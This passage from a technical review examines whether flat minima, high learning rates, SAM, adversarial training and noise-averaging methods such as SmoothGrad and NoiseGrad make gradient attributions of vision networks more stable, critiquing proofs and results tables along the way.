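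Smaller gradients can even make the attribution's direction less stable. Take a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$ with 100 features and add Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ to each weight. The attribution is $w$, and the noise moves it by about $0.01 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.1$, whatever $w$ is. If $w$ has length 1, the cosine similarity between the attributions before and after the noise is about 0.995. If $w$ has length 0.1, it is about 0.71. For squared loss, the trace of the Hessian is the average squared length of the inputs, so it is the same for both models.

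Multiplicative noise would affect the two models equally, because it shrinks with the weights. For additive noise, a useful guarantee would have to limit the change in the gradient relative to the gradient's length. That requires an upper bound on the mixed derivative and a lower bound on the gradient's length, and the first-layer argument provides neither. With weight decay, Meyer and colleagues found that the gradients changed far less but the feature rankings were only somewhat steadier, which is consistent with this reasoning.

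Chen and colleagues found a similar division between size and shape in networks with several outputs. They measured local dimensionality, which indicates whether a network responds to input changes in many directions or mainly in a few. Multiplying all the sensitivities by the same number leaves this measure unchanged, so an upper limit on the size of the sensitivities cannot determine it. In their experiments, local dimensionality was less closely related to sharpness than sensitivity was.

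### Confidence and the cross-entropy loss

The theorems above assume squared loss. Cross-entropy can become flat simply because the network is confident. For an example of the positive class in a two-class problem, the network produces a logit $z$ and converts it to a probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, and the loss is $-\log p$. The first derivative of the loss with respect to $z$ is $p - 1$, and the second is $p(1-p)$.

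In a plain ReLU network, the logit is linear in each individual weight as long as no unit switches on or off. The example's contribution to the trace is then

$$\mathrm{tr}(H) = p(1-p)\,\|\nabla_\theta z\|^2$$

Combining this with the first-layer inequality gives

$$\|\nabla_x z\|^2 \le \frac{\|W_1\|^2}{\|x\|^2} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{p(1-p)}$$

The bound now has an extra factor, $1/(p(1-p))$, which grows as the network becomes more confident. The table gives this factor at three confidence levels, along with the trace when the squared weight gradient of the logit is 100.

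| Probability $p$ | Logit $z$ | $p(1-p)$ | Trace | Extra factor in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 101 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1,001 |

Between the first row and the last, the loss becomes 90 times flatter as measured by the trace, but the bound on the logit gradient stays the same. Adding 4.7 to the output's constant term would produce exactly this change, because it raises $p$ from 0.9 to 0.999 without altering the gradient of the logit for any input.

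For examples of the other class, the same addition would make the predictions worse. A network can become more confident about both classes by enlarging its final weights. If they grow by a factor of 3.14 and there is no constant term, the logit rises from 2.2 to 6.9, and its input gradient grows by the same factor. The trace still falls by a factor of at least nine, so the loss becomes flatter while the input gradient becomes larger, the opposite of what the squared-loss theorem would suggest.

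The direction of the gradient does not change in this example, so a normalized attribution map of the logit is identical before and after. For two classes, this is also true of the probability, since $\nabla_x p = p(1-p)\nabla_x z$. The magnitude of the probability's attribution shrinks as confidence grows.

This problem complicates some of the evidence from large models. Chen and colleagues measured sharpness, scaled to the weights, and sensitivity, scaled to the inputs, in 181 pretrained vision Transformers. The two were generally positively correlated, although some MobileViT and FastViT models did not fit the pattern. Without the scaling, the measures were not correlated.

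The models were trained with cross-entropy, so Chen and colleagues passed the logits through a sigmoid, the function that turns $z$ into $p$ above, and calculated sharpness from a squared loss on the result. They also measured sensitivity after the sigmoid. The sigmoid is nearly flat where predictions are confident, which lowers both measures, so differences in confidence could explain some of the correlation.

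### Flatness and adversarial robustness

Small input gradients should make a network harder to fool with slight changes to the input. Walter and colleagues examined this idea for networks trained with cross-entropy, using a simplified version of relative flatness for the layer that produces the logits. For one input with features $\phi$, final weights $w$ and predicted probabilities $\hat{y}_j$, they derived

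$$\kappa = \|w\|^2 \, \|\phi\|^2 \sum_j \hat{y}_j(1 - \hat{y}_j)$$

The last factor is again the confidence term. The squared weight norm removes the dependence on rescaling, but $\kappa$ still falls towards zero as the predictions become certain.

They proved that an input change of length $\delta$ raises the loss by at most the sum of a term proportional to $\delta^2\kappa$ and a term proportional to $\delta^3$. The second term does not contain $\kappa$, so even with $\kappa = 0$ the proof guarantees robustness only up to a fixed distance. Both terms also grow with how sensitive the features are to the input, which $\kappa$ does not measure.

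To test the theory, Walter and colleagues multiplied the final weights of trained networks by factors from 0.25 to 50. Larger factors made the loss flatter around most inputs. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, larger factors also made the loss rise much less under a weak attack. With a factor of 50, the loss stayed almost constant for much of an attack and then rose suddenly.

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number does not change which is largest, so each input keeps its label and the network is just as easy to fool. The logit gradients are multiplied by the same number and keep their direction. The experiment is a clean test of flatness, but it also shows that the flatness of the loss can change a great deal without improving either the predictions or the normalized gradient attributions.

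Misclassified inputs can also lie in flat regions. As a stronger attack altered an image, relative sharpness peaked near the boundary between two labels, then fell almost to zero while the loss remained high. Walter and colleagues call this flat region the "Uncanny Valley". The network is confidently wrong there, so low curvature around an input is not evidence that the prediction is correct.

### Robust predictions and robust explanations

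Robust predictions do not guarantee robust attributions either. In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the relationship with attacks that slightly alter a picture to make its attribution map resemble that of another picture. They measured the squared distance between the two maps before and after each attack. A larger distance afterwards means the attack was less successful, which they count as greater robustness.

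They added a term to adversarial training that depends on how much the map changes when random noise is added to the input. Depending on its sign, the term either discourages such changes, which flattens the explanation landscape, or encourages them. The table gives results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with gradient × input. Distances are in units of $10^{-7}$, and adversarial accuracy is accuracy under a separate attack on the predictions.

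| Training | Distance before | Distance after | Share remaining | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.4 | 6.2 | 60% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 16.9 | 6.9 | 41% | 35.1% |
| Adversarial, flattened | 3.6 | 1.3 | 36% | 35.3% |
| Adversarial, sharpened | 19.0 | 7.6 | 40% | 34.9% |

The three adversarially trained networks had almost the same adversarial accuracy, but their distances after the attack ranged from 1.3 to 7.6. The ordinary network had zero adversarial accuracy, but its distance after the attack was close to that of the standard adversarially trained network. The two measures were less separate on Fashion-MNIST, where the flattening term raised the convolutional network's adversarial accuracy from 74.0% to 86.8%.

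Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude that flattening the landscape made explanations less robust, but most of the apparent loss seems to come from a smaller starting distance. In the flattened network, the maps of different pictures were already close together before the attack, which then removed 64% of the distance, compared with 59% after standard adversarial training.

All of these attacks change the input while the weights stay fixed, so they test input robustness and not weight stability.

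## Training for flatness and its effect on attributions

Two common ways to reach a flatter minimum are SAM, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss, and a large learning rate, which makes training unstable at sharp minima. Both can make gradient attributions more stable when the input changes, but the main experiment comparing them did not add noise to the weights.

### How SAM takes a step

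At each training step, SAM climbs a distance $\rho$ uphill, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, derived this step by treating the loss as linear nearby, which places the highest point within that distance straight uphill. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss on a batch of examples at the current weights $\theta$, the update is

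$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L\!\left(\theta + \rho \frac{g}{\|g\|}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the downhill step. The exact derivative would have another term, because the uphill step also depends on $\theta$. Foret and colleagues drop this term to save computation, and in an initial experiment they got worse results when they kept it. SAM needs two backward passes per step, so they let ordinary training run for up to twice as many epochs. On CIFAR-100, a wide ResNet trained with SAM for 200 epochs had a test error of 16.5%, compared with 18.8% for ordinary training.

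In the two-weight network $f(x) = v \cdot w \cdot x$, SAM reduces the imbalance $v^2 - w^2$, which ordinary gradient descent with very small steps leaves unchanged. Suppose $v > w > 0$ and $vw$ is slightly above 1. The gradient is proportional to $(w, v)$, so the uphill step takes the weights to $v + \rho w/n$ and $w + \rho v/n$, where $n = \sqrt{v^2 + w^2}$. The output there is about $\rho n$ too high. Using the gradient from that point, a small downhill step changes the imbalance by

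$$-2\eta\rho n \left[v\left(w + \frac{\rho v}{n}\right) - w\left(v + \frac{\rho w}{n}\right)\right] = -2\eta\rho^2 (v^2 - w^2)$$

The result is the same when $vw$ is slightly below 1. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\rho = 0.05$, halving the imbalance takes about 140,000 steps, so a network that starts at $v = 10$, $w = 0.1$ drifts slowly towards $v = w = 1$. SAM improves weight stability in this network, because the attribution stays close to 1 while its standard deviation under additive noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ falls from 1.0 to 0.14.

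SAM makes no such difference in the model $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ with one training example at $x = 1$. The gradient of the loss is always proportional to $(1, 1)$, so the uphill and downhill steps both change $w$ and $b$ by equal amounts. The difference $w - b$ therefore keeps its starting value, so the final attribution depends on the starting weights as it does in ordinary training. All the minima are equally flat, so favoring flat minima does not single one out.

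### The learning rate as a limit on curvature

Near a minimum with a single weight, the loss is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\delta^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature and $\delta$ is the distance from the minimum. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $\delta$ to $(1 - \eta\lambda)\delta$, so the distance shrinks only if $\lambda < 2/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.01$, the limit is 200. Each step overshoots the minimum at both $\lambda = 150$ and $\lambda = 250$, but it halves the distance in the first case and multiplies it by 1.5 in the second.

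In a network with many weights, the same limit applies to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that this eigenvalue typically rises during full-batch training until it reaches $2/\eta$, and then stays at or just above that value. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the loss goes up and down between steps but keeps falling over longer periods.

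*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) treats $2/\eta$ as a universal sharpness threshold for full-batch gradient descent, but training does not always reach it. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilize and the learning rate is small enough to let it rise.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a few examples per step, gives a stronger limit. Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that if SGD is stable at a minimum, then

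$$\mathrm{tr}(H) \le \frac{2}{\eta}$$

The theorem assumes squared loss, a perfect fit and one example per step. A minimum is "stable" if small random displacements from it do not grow on average when the network's outputs are treated as linear in the weights.

The limit follows from a single step. Displace every weight by independent noise with variance $s^2$, and write $g_i$ for the gradient of the output on example $i$ with respect to the weights. A training step on that example changes the displacement from $\delta$ to $\delta - \eta\, g_i (g_i \cdot \delta)$. Averaged over the noise, its squared length changes by

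$$s^2\left(\eta^2 \|g_i\|^4 - 2\eta \|g_i\|^2\right)$$

For stability, the average of this over the examples must not be positive. The average of $\|g_i\|^2$ is $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, and the average of $\|g_i\|^4$ is at least $\mathrm{tr}(H)^2$. So $\eta\,\mathrm{tr}(H)^2 \le 2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$, which gives the limit. The true limit is lower when the gradients' lengths vary a lot between examples.

In the two-weight network, a learning rate of 0.01 allows traces up to 200, so training can settle at $v = 10$, $w = 0.1$, where the trace is about 100. A rate of 0.05 lowers the limit to 40, which rules out that minimum. The balanced network, with a trace of 2, remains stable at both rates. A higher learning rate can therefore improve weight stability under additive noise without changing the function the network computes. In the $w \cdot x + b$ example, the trace is 2 at every minimum, so neither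 the learning rate nor SAM can determine the attribution.

### From the learning rate to the input

Mehrpanah and colleagues, in a paper for ICML 2026, argue that a high learning rate also makes attributions more robust to changes in the input. They study the input Hessian $H_x$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. They state in Proposition 1 that if two networks are trained by SGD at constant learning rates $\eta_1 < \eta_2$, the largest eigenvalue of $H_x$, on average over the randomness of training, is approximately no greater at the higher rate.

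The proposition has three assumptions:

- training has nearly converged to a stable minimum;
- the loss has second derivatives with respect to both weights and inputs;
- the coupling constant $c(x)$, which links the input gradient to the weight gradient, does not fall as the learning rate rises.

The proof runs as follows.

1. Split each Hessian into a part $G$, built from first derivatives of the logits, and a part $F$, built from their second derivatives. Drop $F$, on the grounds that it is negligible when the network is confident.

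2. Use Wu and Su's limit for the weights. Write the trace as $\mathrm{tr}(G_\theta) = 2/\eta - \varepsilon_l$, where $\varepsilon_l \ge 0$ is the amount by which it falls short of the limit.

3. Use the bound that links weights and inputs. Write $c\,\lambda_{\max}(G_x) = \mathrm{tr}(G_\theta) - \varepsilon_g$, where $\varepsilon_g \ge 0$ is the slack in that bound.

4. Combine the two equations:

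$$\lambda_{\max}(G_x) = \frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{2}{\eta} - \varepsilon_l - \varepsilon_g\right)$$

5. Compare the two learning rates. The higher rate has a smaller $2/\eta$ and a $c$ that is no smaller. Mehrpanah and colleagues add that both residuals, $\varepsilon_l$ and $\varepsilon_g$, shrink as the rate grows, and conclude that the input curvature falls.

The assumption about $c(x)$ was tested on a three-layer network trained on MNIST. The average $c(x)$ rose with the learning rate, most clearly late in training. But the assumption is partly circular, as is the bound that $c(x)$ comes from.

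### Gaps in the proof

The last step of the proof does not follow. The formula subtracts the residuals, so if they shrink as the learning rate grows, this raises the curvature at the higher rate. Suppose $c = 1$ for both networks, and the residuals add up to 190 at $\eta = 0.01$ and 5 at $\eta = 0.1$. The curvature is then $200 - 190 = 10$ at the lower rate and $20 - 5 = 15$ at the higher rate. These numbers satisfy all the proof's assumptions about $c$ and the residuals but reverse its conclusion.

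The conclusion would follow if the residuals were always the same fraction of $2/\eta$. Mehrpanah and colleagues report that the trace closely tracks $2/\eta$ in practice, which would make $\varepsilon_l$ small. But $\varepsilon_g$ can still be large, because the bound linking weights and inputs is generally loose in deep networks. Under its assumptions, the argument shows only that an upper limit on the input curvature falls. The curvature itself may be far below that limit at both learning rates.

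The proof also bounds a different quantity from the one the experiments measure. It bounds $\lambda_{\max}(G_x)$, which for squared loss and a single output is the squared length of the input gradient. The experiments measure how far the gradient's direction turns when the input changes.

Mehrpanah and colleagues compute attributions of the negative log-probability $-\log p$ rather than the logit, and this brings the two quantities closer together, but not by enough. With two classes and logit $z$, the gradient of $-\log p$ is $-(1-p)\nabla_x z$, and its derivative with respect to the input is

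$$H_x = p(1-p)\,\nabla_x z\, \nabla_x z^\top - (1-p)\,\nabla_x^2 z$$

The part containing $p(1-p)$ is $G_x$, and the part containing $\nabla_x^2 z$ is $F_x$. Both contain the factor $1-p$, so both vanish as the network becomes confident, and high confidence does not justify dropping just one of them. $G_x$ can change the gradient only along $\nabla_x z$, so it affects the attribution's length, and any change in direction comes from $F_x$. In the two-class case, the proof therefore bounds the part of the curvature that has no effect on a normalized map.

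With more than two classes, $G_x$ can also change the attribution's direction, because a shift in probability between the wrong classes changes how their gradients are weighted. In a ReLU network, $\nabla_x^2 z$ is zero as long as no unit switches on or off, and the gradient jumps when one does. A bound on $G_x$ does not cover these jumps.

The experiments also differ from the theory in their training conditions. Wu and Su assume squared loss and convergence to a perfect fit, whereas the experiments train classifiers with a decaying learning rate and stop at a chosen loss. In the MNIST network, higher learning rates reduced sensitivity well before convergence, which a proof about the end of training cannot explain. Mehrpanah and colleagues describe their result as an average trend that cannot be used to rank individual networks and may not hold early in training or with adaptive optimizers.

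### Seven training methods on Imagenette

The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained ResNet50 and ViT-B/16, a vision Transformer, from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They compared a baseline with six alternatives: a smooth activation function used throughout training, one swapped in after training, a penalty on the input gradient, adversarial training, SAM, and a high learning rate.

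The networks were tested with an attack that altered each of 500 images in ten small steps, aiming to turn the plain gradient as far as possible while hardly changing the predicted log-probabilities. The sensitivity score is the distance between the normalized gradients before and after the attack, from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions). A score of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees, 0.30 to 17 degrees and 0.10 to 6 degrees.

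| Method | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | ViT accuracy | ViT sensitivity | Forward + backward passes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77% | 0.61 ± 0.54 | 67% | 0.11 | 1 + 1 |
| Smooth activation, during training | 75% | 0.10 ± 0.21 | 63% | 0.07 | 1 + 1 |
| Smooth activation, after training | 10% | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 59% | 0.06 | 1 + 1 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 ± 0.31 | 74% | 0.08 | 1 + 2 |
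| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 ± 0.29 | 68% | 0.08 | 2 + 2 |
| SAM | 79% | 0.30 ± 0.54 | 66% | 0.10 | 2 + 2 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 ± 0.24 | 73% | 0.07 | 1 + 1 |

For ResNet50, SAM halved the average sensitivity, and the high learning rate cut it to a sixth while raising accuracy by six points. The gradient penalty gave similar sensitivity and slightly higher accuracy, but it requires second derivatives and took about four times as long to train. Replacing the activation function after training gave the lowest sensitivity, but that score is meaningless because the change reduced ResNet50's accuracy to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

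The spreads are large because the amount of change varied so much between images. SAM's figures would fit about a quarter of the maps changing by 1.3 and the rest not changing at all, so a low average doesn't rule out a severe change in the map for a particular image. With 500 images, the averages are fairly precise (the standard error for SAM is about 0.02), but the standard error accounts only for the choice of images, not for variation from retraining the networks.

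SAM and the ResNet50 baseline used a learning rate of 0.005, while the high-rate network used 0.5, so the table doesn't show that a high learning rate is inherently better than SAM. Mehrpanah and colleagues kept the lower rate for the other methods because several of them diverge at higher rates. A fairer comparison would test SAM at several learning rates up to the point where it diverges. The published tables also omit the weight Hessian of the trained networks, so flatness is only one possible reason for the improvement.

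In tests with different activation functions, very large learning rates raised the average sensitivity again. Varying weight decay had much less effect than varying the learning rate, although weight decay did make gradients more stable under retraining in Meyer and colleagues' small tabular networks.

The Transformer diverged when trained with a single high learning rate, probably because its final features are large, which gives the loss a high curvature in the classifier's weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore used a rate of 0.1 for the body of the network and 0.01 for the classifier. Sensitivity fell from 0.11 to 0.07, but there was little room for improvement.

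SAM's benefit also depended on the attribution method. In ResNet50, it reduced the sensitivity of Grad-CAM from 0.22 to 0.12 but increased that of Integrated Gradients from 0.10 to 0.16. The high learning rate reduced both to 0.05.

On smaller datasets, SAM sometimes did worse than the baseline. The next table gives the average sensitivity of plain gradients on CIFAR-10 and on STL10, another collection of small photographs.

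| Network and dataset | Baseline | SAM | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34, STL10 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| ViT-Tiny, STL10 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute the Transformer's poor results on STL10 to a lack of training data. The "high" rate for that network's body was only twice the baseline rate, which may also explain why it had so little effect.

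### Random changes to the input

SAM did better when random changes to the input replaced the attack. In ResNet50, average sensitivity was 0.15 with both SAM and the high learning rate, and 0.23 with the baseline. In ViT-B/16, it was 0.04 with SAM, 0.01 with the high learning rate and 0.05 with the baseline.

In the high-rate ResNet50, random changes scored 0.15 but the attack scored only 0.10. The worst change of a given size must have at least as large an effect as the average change of that size, so either the random changes were larger or the attack failed to find the worst case. The attack scores may therefore understate how far the maps can turn.

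Both tests measure input robustness and leave the weights unchanged, so the results do not establish that SAM or a high learning rate improves weight stability in these networks. A simple test would be to add the same noise to the weights of each trained network and compare the maps. The result is hard to predict from the existing evidence. Flatter minima help under additive noise in the two-weight network, but Meyer and colleagues found that higher learning rates made gradients less stable when they retrained networks on slightly different data. These findings are compatible, because a network may be stable around its own minimum even if retraining takes it to a different one.

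### Why attention maps are an exception

People often explain a Transformer by its attention maps instead of its gradients. In each layer, the network computes a score for every pair of image patches. Softmax then converts each patch's scores into positive attention weights that add up to one.

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the entropy of the attention weights limits how much an attention map can change. The entropy of weights $a_1, \dots, a_T$ is $-\sum_i a_i \log a_i$, which is highest when attention is uniform and zero when it all goes to one patch. If every map a layer can produce has high entropy, the maps are all nearly uniform and therefore similar. With two patches and no lower limit on entropy, attention can move from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, a Euclidean distance of 1.41. If the entropy must be at least 0.5, the furthest it can move is from about $(0.8, 0.2)$ to $(0.2, 0.8)$,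 a distance of 0.85.

Higher learning rates produce larger scores, which make attention more concentrated. In one of ViT-B/16's later layers, the average entropy fell from 5.3 to 4.1 as the learning rate rose from 0.001 to 0.45. A high learning rate could therefore make attention maps less robust while making gradients more robust.

The proof assumes that an attacker can reach every map whose entropy is above the minimum, but a real attack can reach only the maps that small changes to the image produce. For example, a layer that always gives all its attention to the first patch has zero entropy, yet its map never changes. Low entropy allows large changes but doesn't make them likely, so the argument again gives an upper limit rather than a prediction.

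One experiment tested the role of normalization by replacing softmax with unnormalized attention, which passes the two factors of each score through an activation function, multiplies them, and uses the product directly. The table gives the average sensitivity to attacks on Imagenette. Rollout and flow are methods that follow attention through successive layers.

| Attention map | Softmax, baseline | Softmax, high rate | Unnormalized, baseline | Unnormalized, high rate |
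|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Average of layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

With softmax, the high rate had no benefit and roughly doubled or tripled the sensitivity of three kinds of map. Without normalization, it made three kinds of map less sensitive, left one unchanged and made one more sensitive. Even then, the final layer's map was more than twice as sensitive as in the ordinary Transformer, so removing softmax is not a practical remedy.

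Other results fit the entropy explanation less well. The high learning rate improved unnormalized attention only with the activation function GELU, and not with ReLU, softplus or the other alternatives. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that removing normalization is necessary but not sufficient. However, in their ordinary softmax Transformer on CIFAR-10, both the high learning rate and SAM cut the sensitivity of the final layer's map from 0.91 to 0.00, which suggests that removing normalization isn't always necessary. The average entropy was within 0.0001 of its maximum for the baseline, the high learning rate and SAM. Maps so close to uniform should hardly be able to change, so entropy does not explain the baseline's high score or the improvement.

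### SAM can change more than flatness

Training with SAM doesn't guarantee a flatter minimum by every measure. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* compares ordinary networks with networks trained using weight decay, data augmentation or SAM, with matching random seeds. Its sharpness measures include relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, which don't change under rescaling, and the average change in loss at 100 nearby settings of the weights. The regularized networks often finished at sharper minima than the ordinary ones. They also tended to classify new images better, give better-calibrated probabilities, withstand perturbations better and make the same predictions across runs more often.

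The paper's explanation is that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. In its experiments on small synthetic problems, data that required a tighter boundary between classes led to sharper minima, even in networks that generalized perfectly. Differences in confidence may also contribute, because relative flatness depends on confidence under the cross-entropy loss, as Walter and colleagues showed by rescaling the final weights. An unregularized network that fits its training images with near certainty can therefore look very flat. Augmentation makes the images harder to fit and leaves the network less certain.

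These results concern predictions, and networks that agree on their predictions can still have different attributions. But the results mean that an experiment on SAM does not necessarily test the effect of flatness. Attributing steadier attributions to flatness requires measuring flatness in the trained networks, preferably in more than one way.

SAM also changes which features a network learns. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, trained networks on datasets in which two features both help to predict the label, such as the type of bird and the background in Waterbirds. They then measured how well each network represented each feature by training a simple classifier on the network's final representation, using data in which the two features were independent. The table gives the error rates.

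| Dataset | Easier feature, SGD | Easier feature, SAM | Harder feature, SGD | Harder feature, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour, gender) | 10.9% | 8.7% | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds (bird, background) | 11.7% | 7.8% | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-MNIST (digit, object) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 12.7% | 10.2% |

Springer and colleagues explain the improvement by two effects of the uphill step, which spreads the training signal more evenly over the examples and slows further learning of features that the network already represents well. In a small artificial problem, they obtained both effects by moving only the final layer's weights uphill.

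Differences in the features that SAM and ordinary networks use could also explain any difference between their attributions. If an ordinary network relies on the background and a SAM network uses both the background and the bird, faithful attribution maps of the two should differ. The SAM network's map might also be more stable because the network doesn't depend on a single feature. The curvature around the final weights need not be the cause of either effect.

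### Adversarial training and sparse maps

Adversarial training is like SAM, but it minimizes the loss at the worst nearby image instead of the worst nearby weights. It tends to produce sparse gradient maps, in which a few pixels have most of the total score.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) traces this sparsity to the kind of attack used in training. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$, the output of a linear model with gradient $w$ can change by at most $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. The gradients $(3, 4)$ and $(5, 0)$ have the same length, but with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the attacker can change the output by 0.7 for the first and only 0.5 for the second. Training against such attacks therefore favours gradients with few non-zero entries.

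Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of many examples, many hidden units and very small attacks. They studied a training objective closely related to adversarial training but not always identical to it. Their theory explains why the maps become sparse, but it does not imply that they become stable.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* tests sparsity and stability separately, on 1,000 images per dataset that all the compared networks classified correctly. Adversarial training made maps sparser and more stable under random input noise. But it worsened relative output stability, which compares the change in a map with the change in the network's output (lower is better). The table gives the results for plain gradients. Sparsity is measured by the Gini index, which approaches 1 when a few pixels hold all the score. "Smoothed"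 refers to adversarial training with an added layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps.

| Dataset | Sparsity, ordinary | Sparsity, adversarial | Output stability, ordinary | Output stability, adversarial | Output stability, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

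The higher scores may reflect steadier outputs rather than less steady maps. Relative output stability divides the change in the map by the change in the output, and adversarial training is designed to make the output change less. Suppose noise changes an ordinary network's map by 20% and its output by 0.10, while it changes an adversarially trained network's map by 10% and its output by 0.04. The ratio rises from 2 to 2.5 even though the second map changes half as much. The two changes need to be reported separately to show which one raised the ratio.

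Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on Imagenette, where smoothing lowered it further to 66.6%. Participants in a 65-person study rated the smoothed maps as more sufficient and trustworthy, but such ratings do not test whether the maps would remain stable if the weights changed.

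## Averaging attributions over noisy copies of one network

SAM and high learning rates change the network, but when a network is already in use, a developer can change the attribution by computing it many times under random noise and averaging the results. SmoothGrad adds noise to the input, NoiseGrad multiplies the weights by noise, and FusionGrad does both. In a ReLU network, either kind of noise changes the expected gradient only if it switches units on or off.

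### SmoothGrad

*SmoothGrad* (2017) suggests that gradient maps look noisy because the gradient fluctuates rapidly between pictures that look identical. The remedy is to average it over $N$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\phi^{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla_x f(x + \xi^{(n)}, \theta), \qquad \xi^{(n)} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I)$$

The recommended noise $s$ is 10–20% of the difference between the picture's highest and lowest pixel values, and the map hardly changes beyond about 50 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar settings, with noise of 5–20% and about 50 copies.

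As $N$ grows, the average gradient approaches the gradient of a smoothed model, $\tilde f(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x + \xi, \theta)]$, because averaging and differentiating can happen in either order. Sarpong and Commey point out that this holds only if the gradients are averaged without taking absolute values. If a pixel's gradient is 1 in half the copies and −1 in the rest, the signed average is 0, but the average absolute value is 1, which isn't the gradient of any smoothed model.

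Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, dispute that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient. They write the average as the plain gradient plus a series of higher derivatives, and they find no term in it that corresponds to smoothing. However, the series as a whole does the smoothing. For a gradient of $\cos(kx)$, it adds up to

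$$e^{-k^2 s^2/2}\cos(kx)$$

With $s = 0.2$, a slow wave ($k = 1$) keeps 98% of its height and a fast ripple ($k = 10$) keeps 14%. The series also requires a function with many derivatives, and a ReLU network is not one. The higher derivatives of a logit are all zero wherever no unit switches, so the series predicts that SmoothGrad has no effect, even if the noise is large enough to switch many units.

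Averaging has a large effect in practice. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that using 50 copies with 15% noise cut the maximum sensitivity of the gradient to input changes from 1.448 to 0.735 and raised one localization score from 0.556 to 0.789. However, adding noise to images can push pixel values outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that as much as 12.6% of samples can be affected and attributes some of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to them.

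### NoiseGrad and FusionGrad

*BayesGrad* (Akita, Nakago and colleagues, 2018) randomizes the weights instead of the input. It explains networks that classify molecules, where adding noise to an atom's features produces something that is no longer an atom. The method uses dropout, which sets a random selection of weights to zero, and averages the size of the gradient over 100 such copies of the network. It was tested on 30 networks, each trained on 1,000 compounds to detect a particular ring of atoms. The average score for locating the ring was 0.506 with the plain gradient, 0.514 with SmoothGrad and 0.544 with dropout. Combining dropout with input noise gave 0.536, which is lower than dropout alone.

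NoiseGrad replaces dropout with Gaussian factors. Bykov and colleagues present this short algorithm as a low-compute substitute for sampling from a Bayesian posterior.

1. For every weight, draw a random factor from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$.

2. Multiply each weight by its factor.

3. Compute the attribution for the original input with this noisy network.

4. Restore the original weights and repeat with new factors, $K$ times in all.

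5. Average the $K$ attributions.

Write $\phi(x, \theta)$ for any attribution method and $\theta \odot \eta$ for the weights after each has been multiplied by its own factor. Then

$$\phi^{NG}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \phi(x, \theta \odot \eta^{(k)}), \qquad \eta_j^{(k)} \sim \mathcal{N}(1, \sigma^2)$$

FusionGrad gives each noisy network $N$ noisy inputs:

$$\phi^{FG}(x) = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \phi(x + \xi^{(n)}, \theta \odot \eta^{(k)})$$

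The right $\sigma$ differs between networks, so Bykov and colleagues choose it by its effect on accuracy. If $A(\sigma)$ is the accuracy under noise and $A_{\text{chance}}$ is the accuracy of guessing, the relative accuracy drop is

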